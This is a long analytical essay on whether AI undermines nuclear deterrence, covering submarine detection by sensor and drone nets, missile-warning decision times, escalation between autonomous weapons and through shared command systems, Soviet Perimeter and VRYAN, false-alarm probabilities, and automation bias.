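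Fetter and Sankaran asked whether quantum sensors could extend the range at which submarines can be detected. The best-known type, a superconducting magnetometer invented in 1964, is about a thousand times more sensitive than a conventional one. Because a submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, that sensitivity gives only ten times the range, a few kilometres. A sensor at the theoretical limit might reach 10 kilometres. Operators would also have to filter out natural fluctuations in the Earth's field, which are many orders of magnitude larger than the signals such a device can register. Quantum gravity sensors would work at a few hundred metres at best.

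They concluded that quantum magnetometers "would not make the oceans transparent", though a line of them might help to watch a strait. But their article's abstract lists submarines among the forces that a combination of new technologies could expose. The article mentions this possibility again at the end but doesn't analyze it.

Fewer sensors would be needed if they moved. Fetter and Sankaran assume that an underwater drone travels at 12 kilometres an hour. At that speed, a drone with a 10-kilometre detection radius would sweep about 5,800 square kilometres a day, so about 1,700 drones could sweep 10 million square kilometres daily.

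Limited battery range raises the number of drones needed again. Russia's Surrogat, an underwater drone designed to imitate a submarine, has an advertised range of 1,400 kilometres. If it searched 500 kilometres from its base, it would use 1,000 kilometres of that range travelling there and back, leaving 400 for the search. Keeping 1,700 drones searching would then take about 6,000, before allowing for charging time. The drone could not search at all more than 700 kilometres from a base or mother ship. A drifting sensor needs much less power, but currents would carry it away from its place in the net.

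Submerged drones have trouble communicating because radio barely penetrates seawater. A drone has to surface, reach a cable or send its findings by sound. If it sends only short reports of what it has detected, it leaves out faint evidence that might have pointed to a submarine when combined with another sensor's data. Sending full recordings would preserve that evidence but could overload the link. Any transmission may also reveal the drone to the submarine's defenders.

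False alarms add the most work. If 32,000 sensors each decide once a minute whether they have heard a submarine, they make about 46 million decisions a day. An error rate of one in a million would mean about 46 false alarms a day for the navy to investigate, and one in 100,000 would mean about 460. Operators can make the sensors less sensitive, but this shortens their range. If the detection radius fell from 10 to 5 kilometres, the net would need 127,000 sensors. Stefanick warns that above a certain density of false alarms, tracking programs can lose their targets however much computing power they have. A defender could also cause false alarms deliberately. Fetter and Sankaran suggest releasing hundreds or thousands of cheap magnetic decoys for each submarine.

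### Detecting a submarine is not the same as trailing it

A daily sweep would miss some submarines, because a submarine can move into water that a drone has already searched. In the standard model of random search, the chance of having detected a moving target after a time t is

1 − e^(−t/T),

where T is the time needed to sweep the whole area once. The chance is 63 per cent after one sweep and 95 per cent after three. For ten submarines, as for ten launchers, the chance of having found them all would then be only about 60 per cent.

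Submarine detections go out of date quickly. A submarine moving at 5 knots covers about 220 kilometres in a day, so a day after losing contact the hunter would have to search a circle of roughly 155,000 square kilometres. To disarm its enemy, an attacker must locate every submarine at the same time and keep track of them all until its weapons arrive, because one undetected submarine could still destroy many cities.

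In practice, this means following each submarine continuously. The pursuer must be quieter than its target and at least as fast, and must keep manoeuvring to judge the distance. Stefanick doubts that battery-powered drones could do this in the next decade or two, and Fetter and Sankaran think only a nuclear-powered drone would have enough speed and endurance.

The United States tracked Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War without AI. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, recalled that the navy could do "a body count" of them and know exactly where they were. American attack submarines were much quieter than the boats they followed and could pick them up as they left port. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage over Russia or China. The United States had 96 attack submarines in 1985 and about 50 in 2022.

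### American, British and Chinese submarines

The risk differs greatly between countries. American submarines leave their ports for open ocean that rivals can hardly contest. Defense One (2020) also quotes Owen Cote, an MIT specialist in submarine warfare, who wrote in 2019 that only the United States had the global presence and range of forces to make "even very quiet submarines potentially vulnerable". If he is right, any loss of concealment would mainly help the United States.

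British submarines must pass north or south of Ireland to reach deep water. Gower estimated that a barrier across both routes would take several hundred drones with a range of 1 kilometre, or about a thousand with a more realistic 500 metres. That is affordable, but he doubted it would work. Soviet spy ships and submarines watched the same routes for most of the Cold War without success, and trawlers would scoop up many of the drones. An attacker would also have to place the drones close to the British coast unnoticed.

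Chinese submarines are probably noisier than American ones, and they would have to pass through monitored straits to reach the Pacific. China and Russia therefore keep their missile submarines mostly in nearby waters that their own ships, aircraft and sensors protect. An American submarine hunting there is also a target. If Chinese sensors are likely to find the American submarine three times as quickly as it finds a missile submarine, the chance that they find it first is 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75 per cent. Sensors and drones are also easier to supply, recharge and connect to shore close to home. For these reasons, Stefanick expects new technology to protect submarines more than it threatens them.

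China's recent programmes fit his argument. Defense One's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* describes a planned five-layer network for tracking submarines across several seas. In August 2025 Chinese and Russian forces practised sharing tracks in real time near Vladivostok, and Chinese state media said the aim was to leave deep-diving submarines nowhere to hide. Sharing data in an exercise is much easier than finding a submarine that is trying to escape. The Guardian judged that much of the recent run of detection claims, most of it from China, was speculative.

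Governments keep building submarines. Michael Horowitz, who had written on autonomous weapons for the 2019 special issue, told a US congressional commission in February 2026 that China was part-way through arguably the most consequential expansion of undersea power since the Cold War, and that the nuclear-powered and nuclear-armed boats had drawn the most attention in Washington (Horowitz 2026, *Testimony Prepared for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*). A new class of missile submarine has been the US Navy's top shipbuilding priority since 2013. This spending suggests that both navies expect their submarines to stay hidden, although they may also think the alternatives are worse.

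### What secrecy hides

Navies say little in public about what they can detect, and they have reasons to slant what they do say. In 2018 the American commander in the Pacific told Congress that China's missile submarines "must be countered", without saying how. The same year a retired US naval intelligence officer testified that the boats were quiet enough that the navy could not be sure of finding them in a crisis. Both statements could help to justify more spending. Gower, who was in a position to know, wrote that nothing about drones had caused him undue concern when he left his post. Outsiders cannot check his assessment, and he wrote that the government would never debate the evidence openly.

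Fetter and Sankaran found almost no public information on something as basic as how well navies reduce their submarines' magnetism. They noted that navies are commonly assumed to remove 95 to 99 per cent of it. A submarine with 95 per cent removed has five times the magnetic field of one with 99 per cent removed. A given sensor could detect it about 1.7 times as far away, so a net would need only about a third as many sensors.

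A navy that learned to follow its rival's submarines would try to hide the fact, as the United States did in the Cold War, so the lack of public evidence is only weakly reassuring. It is more reassuring about American submarines in the open ocean than about Chinese submarines leaving harbour. A few quiet attack submarines waiting outside a port might go unnoticed for years, but thousands of drones searching the open ocean would be noticed because of their bases, tenders and radio traffic.

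## Does AI shorten decisions and make unintended escalation likelier?

Deterrence by retaliation requires weapons that survive an attack and a leader with time to decide. Writers on AI often use "compressed decision-making" to cover two worries. One is that a leader warned of incoming missiles will have fewer minutes to think. The other is that a conventional war between nuclear powers, fought by fast and partly automatic forces, could turn nuclear without anyone intending it. The two worries should be considered separately because AI may give a leader more time in a missile alert and less in a conventional war.

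### How many minutes does a leader have?

In a nuclear alert, the missile's flight time sets the limit. Altmann and Sauer put it at 10 to 30 minutes for ballistic missiles and several hours for bombers and cruise missiles. If a government plans to launch on warning, other steps use up part of the flight. Sensors have to detect the launch, officers have to assess whether it is real, someone has to brief the leader, and crews have to receive and carry out the order. What remains is the time to decide:

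time to decide = flight time − (detection + assessment + briefing + launch).

The range of flight times in the table comes from Altmann and Sauer. The minutes for the other steps are illustrative round numbers, and real ones would vary with the sensors, the time of day and the attack.

| Step | Without AI | With AI | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 min | 1 min | Sensors have to see the launch |
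| Assessment | 3 min | 1 min | Officers have to rule out a false alarm |
| Briefing | 3 min | 3 min | People have to reach the leader and explain |
| Launch | 5 min | 5 min | Crews have to verify the order and fire |
| Left for deciding, 30-minute flight | 17 min | 20 min | |
| Left for deciding, 15-minute flight | 2 min | 5 min | |
| Left for deciding, 10-minute flight | none | none | |

AI could shorten detection, because recognising an enemy launch means finding a pattern, and it could shorten assessment, because software can compare several sensors at once. It can do little to shorten the briefing or the retaliatory launch, and it can't change the enemy missile's flight time, which depends on the missile's speed and how close to the target it is based. On these assumptions AI gives the leader three more minutes, so the claim that it leaves less time in an alert is wrong for ballistic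 missiles.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, makes the same reply. Faster recognition of a launch could "buy back time" for the leader, who might then reason slowly instead of reacting on instinct. He adds that no evidence yet settles the matter, because armed forces have only begun to bring modern AI into nuclear operations. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) also argued that autonomous systems, used properly, could give decision-makers more time in a crisis.

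A few minutes can matter a great deal in judging a missile warning. According to Arab News, Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty during the 1983 false alarm, doubted the warning because the system showed only five missiles, and he expected a real American first strike to involve hundreds or thousands. He needed time to think more than he needed data. But a government that insists on confirmation from ground radar must wait until the missile rises above the radar's horizon, and faster software does not shorten that wait.

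The extra minutes could also tempt a government into a riskier plan. In the table, a 15-minute flight leaves two minutes without AI, which most planners would think too few for launch on warning, but the five minutes left with AI might look just feasible. A state that had planned to absorb an attack and then retaliate might therefore adopt launch on warning, exposing itself to false alarms that it could previously have ignored. In *For Better or for Worse* (2019), James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote that China appeared to be considering such a change and was developing the technology for it, though he thought it more likely to adopt the posture in a crisis than to keep it every day. He was writing about warning systems in general and did not mention AI.

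The deadline follows from policy. A government confident that its submarines will survive does not have to fire before the enemy's missiles land, so it can take hours to decide if its communications keep working. The minutes in the table matter most to states that doubt their second-strike capability.

One way AI could shorten an alert is by helping slow weapons go undetected for longer. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour takes two hours to cover 1,800 kilometres, but the defender can respond only once a radar detects it. If that happens 300 kilometres from the target, 20 minutes remain. If the attacker uses AI to plan a route around the radars or to coordinate a swarm of decoys, and the defender first detects the missile at 100 kilometres, under 7 minutes remain. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, reports a similar fear among Chinese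 analysts that American AI could overwhelm China's air defences and leave commanders less time to respond. His example is an anti-ship missile, so the fear concerns conventional attack at least as much as nuclear attack.

### Weapons that react to one another

In conventional war the pressure for speed comes from the weapons. Altmann and Sauer start from the few seconds a remotely controlled aircraft loses while the signal reaches its operator, the operator thinks and the command comes back. An aircraft that chooses its own targets avoids this delay and will usually win. Each side therefore has a reason to remove the operator, even if both would rather keep one. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate authority to machines only for tasks that require reactions faster than a human's, such as cyber or electronic warfare. He conceded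 that a competitor more willing to trust machines could force Washington to reconsider.

If two swarms of armed drones patrolled close to each other during a severe crisis, each side's software would have a fraction of a second to respond to signs of attack, by evading or by firing before it lost its own drones. Either side's software may mistake a malfunction or an unexpected manoeuvre for an attack. Altmann and Sauer argue that nobody could test such an encounter in advance or foresee all its outcomes. The shooting could turn a crisis into a war or escalate an existing one.

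Their evidence comes from commerce. In April 2011 two sellers' pricing programs pushed an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million on Amazon. This can happen without a fault in either program. Suppose one program always sets its price 1 per cent below its rival's and the other sets its price 25 per cent above. Each round of adjustments raises both prices by about 24 per cent, so a $100 book passes $23 million after about 60 rounds. Each rule is sensible on its own, but the combination causes harm, as in Perrow's accidents. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, high-speed trading programs helped bring down share prices in New York until automatic rules suspended trading. Altmann and Sauer point out that stock exchanges have an authority that can impose a pause, while governments at war do not.

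The analogy supports the claim that programs can drive each other to an outcome nobody wanted, but it is a weaker guide to what happens next. Even if two swarms destroyed each other in a minute, as they might, both governments would still have to decide whether to treat the loss as an act of war. In one of Nathan Leys's fictional crises, blaming the software gave a government an excuse not to retaliate. The opening clash in Altmann and Sauer's argument requires no human mistake, but escalation from lost drones to nuclear weapons usually requires a leader who assumes the worst about an accident.

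Altmann and Sauer also describe a route to escalation that depends less on panic. Swarms could attack missile launchers, command centres, antennas or the air intakes of protected sites. This threat would make an enemy more nervous even if the attacker had little hope of disarming it, and a government that really could lose its missiles to a swarm would have good reason to worry. Cheap, uncrewed weapons also make striking first politically easier. Altmann and Sauer limit the argument to rivals who both have such weapons, because a swarm facing only human opponents cannot set off a chain of automatic replies.

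### The fear of losing quickly

A state may also change its nuclear plans before any swarm fires. In his 2019 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, Horowitz examined the greater speed of autonomous weapons, the reduced human control over battlefield choices, and uncertainty about how rivals have programmed their weapons. According to *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, he pointed out that fighting at machine speed can bring defeat as well as victory sooner. He saw "some risk" in automating early warning and potentially a "large risk" in conventional uses of autonomy.

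Horowitz described in 2026 how a government might prepare if it feared that it would lose a conventional war, or that an attack would kill its leaders, before it could make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It could plan to launch on warning, or pre-delegate, which means authorising commanders in advance to fire under certain conditions. Pre-delegation makes it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation, but it gives more people the chance to make a mistake. If each of 20 commanders had a 1 per cent chance of firing wrongly during a crisis, and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrongful launch would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. It would be 1 per cent if one leader with the same error rate kept the authority.

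A leader can calmly choose to give commanders launch authority in advance. If an enemy could destroy the government in an hour, this pre-delegation might be the only way to keep deterrence working. The argument depends on poor judgement only later, when a commander misreads events. Horowitz draws on psychology here, since people who must decide fast tend to rely on instinct and may defer to a program they trust too much. He thinks this combination separates AI from hypersonic missiles, which are also fast.

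He also gives reasons to doubt his own argument. Nuclear powers already plan for conventional defeat, so a fast defeat would not take them wholly by surprise. Losing a conventional war quickly does not destroy a secure nuclear force. Leaders generally dislike arrangements that tie their hands, and armed forces want weapons that work and that they control. He observes that many warnings about AI assume governments will act against these interests. He concludes that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. By that reasoning, the main danger lies with governments that already fear for their arsenals, and AI makes that weakness worse. One complication he allows is that conventional and nuclear forces may share the same command systems.

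### Attacks on shared command systems

*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton 2018), in *International Security*, examines that complication. Armed forces use many of the same satellites, radars and communication links for nuclear and conventional war, so an enemy that attacks them to win a conventional battle also damages the victim's nuclear command. Acton calls these "incidental attacks". His best-known example concerns the satellites that warn the United States of missile launches. He explains in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* that they can also detect conventional missiles, which helps American forces prepare defences in Europe. Russia might attack the satellites to get its conventional missiles through, but the attack would look to Americans like preparation for nuclear war.

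Acton identified three ways in which such an attack could lead to nuclear use. One is ordinary crisis instability, in which a state that is losing its warning or command systems may fear that it must use its nuclear weapons or lose them. For instance, if China planned to launch under attack, American strikes on its early-warning radars could create that fear. If the danger is real, this can happen without any misjudgement.

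He called another route "misinterpreted warning", in which the victim mistakes a conventional attack for the start of a nuclear one. The risk depends heavily on what other reasons the victim sees for the attack. Suppose that during a conventional war with Russia, American leaders see a 2 per cent chance that Moscow is preparing a nuclear attack, and a 90 per cent chance that it would hit the satellites if it were. If the satellites served only nuclear warning, Russia would have little other reason to hit them, so the chance that it would do so without preparing a nuclear attack is perhaps 5 per cent. Losing the satellites should then raise the American estimate of a coming nuclear attack from 2 per cent to about 27 per cent. If the satellites also help conventional defences, Russia might hit them for that reason 60 per cent of the time, and losing them should raise the estimate only to about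 3 per cent.

Shared use thus makes an attack on the satellites far more likely but less alarming to anyone who remembers the conventional motive. Misinterpreted warning happens only if leaders forget that motive or never learn of it. This fits the remedy Acton thinks simplest, which is to raise awareness of the problem inside defence ministries and put a senior official in charge of doing so. But however sensibly its leaders reasoned, the United States would have fewer sensors after losing the satellites and would find it harder to tell whether a nuclear attack was coming.

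The remaining route is the "damage-limitation window". If nuclear war seems unavoidable, the United States plans to destroy as many enemy nuclear weapons as it can to reduce the harm to itself. If its command systems came under attack, its leaders might worry that they would lose the chance to do this before the war turned nuclear, and might escalate. In a preface added after publication, Acton stressed that such an operation would almost certainly fail against Russia or China. He wrote that leaders might still be reluctant to give up the option, partly because they might not understand how ineffective it would be, which is the mistaken belief on which the argument depends.

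Acton named four reasons why entanglement was getting worse. Non-nuclear weapons can threaten more command systems, nuclear command relies more on equipment shared with conventional forces, the United States has cut its spare systems to save money, and the major powers' doctrines call for attacks on an enemy's command systems. AI is not among them, but it could make matters worse by helping staffs find and rank targets. A program that ranks targets by their value in the conventional battle would put a shared radar near the top, unless its data included the radar's nuclear role. Programs could also flag such targets for a senior officer if intelligence had identified them.

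Some analysts doubt that shared systems are so dangerous. The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* points out that several states have attacked dual-capable systems, which can serve in conventional or nuclear war, without causing a nuclear war. Leaders may also leave such systems alone because attacking them is too risky, an effect the brief calls "deterrence through entanglement". The historical record is reassuring about aircraft and missiles that can carry conventional or nuclear warheads, but it bears less on a large attack on a nuclear power's warning satellites, which nobody has attempted. Deterrence through entanglement also works only if the attacker knows which systems are shared and has time to consider the risk.

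### Misreading the enemy

Johnson applied Posen's three causes of inadvertent escalation to AI: the security dilemma, the confusion of war, and offensive military doctrine. AI may contribute to each. Conventional weapons that use AI to find launchers may look like preparations to disarm a rival, even if their owner wants them for defence. A flood of reports, some of them false, may overload leaders who are already short of time. Doctrines that favour early attacks on command systems will be more tempting if AI makes those attacks look easier.

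Leaders' beliefs about AI matter more in this argument than its actual capabilities. Johnson reports that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often from outdated or inaccurate figures, and he compares this to Soviet worries about the missile gap. He writes that inadvertent escalation depends less on whether counterforce attacks would work than on whether the enemy thinks they would. This is reasonable, but it is as hard to refute as Geist and Lohn's claim about trackers that only seem to work. Better information about each side's real capabilities should reduce the danger, and this is one of the few predictions a researcher could check.

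Johnson added disinformation to Posen's list. A third party might spread false reports of a nuclear explosion or of missiles leaving their bases, hoping to set two rivals against each other. In 2018 people in Hawaii received a mistaken phone alert about an incoming ballistic missile, and he imagines North Korea copying the effect on purpose. He also cites the crisis after a terrorist attack in Indian-controlled Kashmir in 2019, when doctored images and false stories spread during a heated election campaign and increased calls for retaliation against Pakistan. These cases show that false information can raise the pressure on a government. They are weak evidence about AI, since people were spreading false stories and altered photographs long before it, and neither episode led to nuclear use.

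Johnson's argument relies on error more than the others in this group. He uses prospect theory, the finding that people take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, to suggest that a regime fearing for its survival would gamble. He adds that crisis instability could come from "irrational behaviour derived from misperception, cognitive biases, or other emotional impulses". Such behaviour is common enough in history to take seriously. But an argument that allows for bias at every step can explain any escalation after the event, and is little help in estimating how likely the next one is.

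### Small wars under a nuclear stalemate

Leaders may also take more risks because they feel safe. In 1961 the American political scientist Glenn Snyder described what scholars now call the stability–instability paradox, in which a more stable nuclear balance makes smaller conflicts more likely. If neither side can win a nuclear war, both have strong reasons to avoid one. Each may then believe that the other will not let a small conflict grow, and so be less afraid to start one.

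Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, distinguishes two readings of the paradox. In the red-line model, which he calls dominant, the nuclear stalemate caps escalation, and limited fighting carries a negligible risk of nuclear war. In the brinkmanship model, limited fighting always carries some risk that events will get out of control, and states may exploit that risk to win concessions, which Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance. Johnson sides with the brinkmanship model and thinks AI strengthens the case for it, because AI makes fighting faster and more complicated, leaving less time to calm a crisis.

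The disagreement is easier to see as a product:

chance of nuclear war = chance of a limited conflict × chance that it escalates.

Suppose two rivals face a 10 per cent chance of a limited conflict in a given year, and such a conflict has a 1 per cent chance of turning nuclear, so the yearly risk of nuclear conflict is 0.1 per cent. If AI tripled the chance of escalation and nothing else changed, the risk would rise to 0.3 per cent. If leaders also noticed the danger and became cautious enough to cut the chance of a limited conflict to 2 per cent, the risk would fall to 0.06 per cent. In the red-line model, the chance that a limited conflict turns nuclear is close to zero, so the number of small wars hardly affects the nuclear risk. In the brinkmanship model, that chance is above zero and leaders can raise it on purpose.

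Unintended escalation might become likelier even with better technology. Johnson borrows an analogy from Robert Jervis, who wrote that better brakes would not make the game of Chicken safer, because the drivers would go faster to frighten each other just as much. Similarly, leaders who trusted AI to give them a clear picture might take greater risks. This is a good objection to the hope that faster detection will calm a crisis, but it assumes that leaders want a certain level of danger, which is true only in some crises.

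The paradox is also hard to reconcile with the claim that AI exposes hidden weapons. If AI undermined second-strike forces, then by Snyder's logic there would be fewer small provocations, because each would be more dangerous. If it left those forces secure, there might be more provocations, but leaders would have less reason to fire first. AI could still raise both risks, for example if a government felt secure when it started a conflict and discovered during the fighting that its forces were exposed. Writers who use both arguments need to say which situation they mean.

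Johnson illustrates his case with two fictional wars over Taiwan in 2030. In the one that gives the times of events, both governments rely on AI systems that assess threats and recommend responses.

| Time | Event in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 06:30 | A Taiwanese patrol boat collides with a Chinese robot vessel and sinks it |
| 07:20 | The American system detects a threat and recommends a show of force |
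| 07:25 | The White House authorises a flight by an autonomous strategic bomber |
| 07:40 | The Chinese system raises its estimate of the threat of an American first strike |
| 07:45 | It recommends a limited conventional attack on American forces |
| 07:50 | Chinese military leaders authorise the attack |
| 07:55 | The American system recommends a limited nuclear response |

A limited nuclear exchange follows and kills millions. No fully autonomous weapon starts the war, and people authorise the decisive steps. The pace is odd because no attack is under way before 07:50 and nothing forces either government to act on its software's recommendations within five minutes. If the White House had waited until noon to send the bomber, the escalation would have stopped. The scenario depends on leaders treating a machine's recommendation as urgent and correct.

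In the other scenario, Chinese drones that have lost contact with their controllers attack an American aircraft carrier without human approval. The United States replies by bombing a naval base on Hainan that houses China's missile submarines. China sees a threat to its deterrent, attacks American bases and explodes a nuclear device at high altitude off Hawaii. This scenario depends less on panic, because software starts the attack and China's interpretation of the raid is reasonable. But it does depend on American planners choosing the submarine base as the target for a limited reply. Posen warned of that kind of target choice in 1982, and planners could make the same mistake without AI.

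Johnson says his stories are meant to illustrate and test assumptions, not to predict. He acknowledges that the method uses unfalsifiable hypotheses and can produce contrived wars, but still concludes that the scenarios support the brinkmanship model. They cannot support it, because he chose the events, and another writer with the same assumptions could have the two governments telephone each other instead. The scenarios are useful for showing which decisions would have to go wrong.

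### AI in the wars and command systems of 2026

The Iran war of 2026 gave a public indication of how much AI can speed up conventional operations. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander, confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to process large volumes of data. According to Arab News, he said that processes that once took hours or days now took seconds, and that people would always make the final decision to shoot. He did not name the systems, and nobody outside the armed forces has published a measurement confirming the speedup.

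When one step of a decision is cut to seconds, the other steps still take time. If a staff spent six of ten hours sorting data and four checking and approving a strike, instant sorting would still leave four hours. The faster sorting then puts pressure on the checks. Arab News also cites reports that AI raised the output of Israeli analysts working on Gaza from some 50 targets a year to a peak of 100 in one day. At 20 minutes each, reviewing 100 targets in a day would take more than 33 hours of staff time. An officer with a few minutes per target is less likely to ask whether a radar or a communications centre also serves nuclear forces, and this is the most direct link between AI and Acton's argument.

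Cooper described the purpose of the tools as making decisions faster than the enemy can react. In conventional war, then, at least one commander presents the time AI saves as a chance to act sooner, which counts against a general hope that it will give people longer to think. AI could still give more time to an officer assessing a missile alert, who faces a fixed deadline, while an officer planning air strikes gains by moving first. The campaign's worst known error, an American strike that hit a girls' school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, most of them children, is poor evidence about AI because the United States has not said whether AI had a part in it.

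The war shows that a powerful state will use AI to speed up conventional attacks, which is a premise of Horowitz's argument. It does not test nuclear escalation, because Iran had no nuclear weapons and was not an equal rival with its own autonomous forces, as Altmann and Sauer's argument requires. It also doesn't show how a nuclear power would respond to such attacks.

RAND Europe found in a 2026 report for the British Foreign Office that non-nuclear command systems are becoming faster and more connected, and that each added connection gives an enemy another point to attack. It judged the current balance of trends "potentially destabilising". Resilient, dispersed systems can strengthen deterrence, but this benefit may be smaller than the risks from dependence on commercial satellites and cables, automation that users do not understand, and pressure to decide quickly. A state unsure whether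 its command systems and its ability to retaliate would survive an attack may have a reason to strike first.

The finding agrees with Acton's emphasis on vulnerable links and gives it some independent support, but the study covers conventional command and assesses trends rather than an observed crisis, so it does not test nuclear escalation either. RAND also identifies some less familiar sources of error. Democracies often spread authority among many people, while more centralised governments may prefer tightly controlled, automated decision-making, and each may misread the other's behaviour. An attack on a commercial cloud provider or an undersea cable may leave a government unsure who did it and whether its armed forces were the target. For such cases the researchers recommend reliable communication channels between rivals, shared research and joint experiments, because they think binding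 treaties are less feasible. A call through such a channel takes minutes, which is usually acceptable for a leader with a secure force but too slow for software in a swarm.

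## What happens when AI enters nuclear warning and command?

Faster warning helps a leader only if the warning is correct and the people who receive it can still doubt it. Both conditions were in question long before AI, because the Soviet Union and the United States automated much of their nuclear warning and command during the Cold War.

### Soviet machines before AI

In September 1983, Soviet satellites falsely reported five American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov faced a siren and a red screen flashing "launch" and "missile strike". The warning system, Oko, gave its report the highest level of confidence. Petrov later said he had put the odds of a real attack at 50/50, but he told his superiors the system had malfunctioned. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that the satellites had measured only a flash. A screen reading "flash" would have left the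 interpretation to Petrov, but it would also have added a step when time was short.

Geist and Lohn described Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after a first strike had killed the leaders, as always requiring a human decision. By most accounts, officers would switch it on in a crisis. Sensors for light, radiation, pressure and ground tremors would monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If they detected one, the system would check whether it could still reach the General Staff. If no order to stop arrived within a set time of between 15 minutes and an hour, launch authority would pass to duty officers in an underground bunker. They could launch rockets to fly over the country and transmit launch codes to missile silos.

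Former Soviet officials disagree about how much of this existed. Some told interviewers that the military had studied and perhaps developed the system but never put it into service. Others said it was active but were unclear about how much it did by itself. Horowitz and his co-authors suggest that the denials may refer only to a fully automatic version. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed that Perimeter existed and was operational, but did not describe what it could do.

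The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, which would be odd if it were meant to frighten Washington. Former officers said it was meant to influence their own leaders, because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies is under less pressure to fire on an ambiguous warning. On this account, automating part of retaliation made launch on warning less tempting, and a false satellite alarm like Petrov's would not have set off the system, which would act only after a nuclear explosion and a loss of contact with the General Staff.

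VRYAN, a less famous Soviet program, is a closer precedent for AI advice. The KGB developed this computer model during the Cold War to compare Soviet and American strength and tell the leadership when only a pre-emptive strike could prevent decisive American superiority. Intelligence officers tended to send in information that matched what their superiors already feared, and the program's results then strengthened those fears, so VRYAN could mislead Soviet leaders without any component failing. Horowitz and his co-authors think that these leaders, many of them trained as engineers, may have found the program's numbers more credible than other assessments. During NATO's Able Archer exercise in November 1983, Moscow allegedly put some forces on higher readiness, believing that the exercise might be cover for an attack.

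### How often is an alarm real?

Attacks are so rare that even a very accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms. Let p be the chance of an attack before the alarm sounds, d the chance that the system detects a real attack, and f the chance that it sounds when there is none. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that an alarm is real is

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f).

Suppose the system makes one assessment an hour and the chance of an attack in any given hour is one in a million. If the system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm once in 10,000 assessments, the chance that an alarm is real is about 1 per cent. The table varies the two rates. All the figures are illustrative, and an hourly chance of one in a million, or almost 1 per cent a year, is probably too high for peacetime.

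| Chance of attack before the alarm | False-alarm rate | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 (two independent sensors) | 99% |

An alarm that should be dismissed on a quiet day should be treated as almost certainly real in a severe crisis. Judging it therefore depends on knowing the political situation, which an officer can consider but a program that receives only sensor data cannot. An advisory program like VRYAN could make matters worse by raising leaders' estimate of the chance of an attack before any alarm sounds. If they thought an attack was a thousand times likelier than it was, a false alarm that should leave their estimate at 1 per cent would raise it to 91 per cent.

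AI could improve these odds by reducing f or by comparing sensors that fail for different reasons. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automated nuclear systems, lists more accurate warning among the main arguments for such systems. The table supports this argument, since a second independent sensor raises the chance that an alarm is real from 1 per cent to 99 per cent.

It would be hard to prove that a system had reached such accuracy. To be 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a false alarm. If each hour of operation counts as a trial, they could collect that many in under four years of peacetime. But few of those hours would resemble the conditions that matter most, when both sides have dispersed their forces and are jamming each other's radars. Nobody has data on real nuclear attacks with which to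 measure d.

Data are scarcer for predicting an attack than for detecting missiles. Every missile test and space launch gives satellites another example of rocket exhaust, but there is no example of a government about to begin a nuclear war. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green add that a state preparing to strike first may look much like one that fears a strike and is preparing to launch under attack. Software that learns normal activity and reports departures from it would help intelligence services, but such a departure is not by itself evidence of an attack.

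Deception breaks the assumption that sensors fail independently, as it does in the hunt for launchers. Early in a crisis, an adversary has a strong incentive to flood intelligence systems with misleading data, and in a war it may destroy some of the sensors. A machine can do worse than an officer if it has learned from clean data and treats a missing signal as an ordinary one. Deception can cause a false alarm or hide a real attack, and governments differ over which they fear more. According to Horowitz and his co-authors, who draw on the analyst Lora Saalman, American officials worry mainly about false alarms, while Chinese officials worry more about missing a disarming strike. In the example, a more sensitive setting that raised the false-alarm rate to one in 1,000 would produce a false alarm about every six weeks, and only one alarm in a thousand would be real.

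### Do people overrule the machine?

Governments usually guard against false alarms by keeping a person between the machine and the weapon. How well this works depends on how often that person rejects a wrong report. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence should raise doubts, makes the person less likely to do so.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports an experiment in which students watched several instruments and responded to events in a simulated flying task. Some students also had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, and it was usually but not always right. When the computer failed to mention an event, the students using it noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for students without a computer. When it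 recommended a wrong action, they followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it and were fully reliable.

A false warning can be almost as dangerous with human review as without it. Suppose the warning system gives a false alarm once every 10,000 hours. If the officer on duty rejects 99 per cent of false alarms, a mistaken warning goes up the chain about once in 114 years. If the officer accepts 65 per cent of them, as the students did, it happens about every 21 months. Officers train for years, and the consequences of an error would weigh on them more heavily than on students in a laboratory, so they should accept somewhere between 1 and 65 per cent of false alarms, but the actual figure is unknown.

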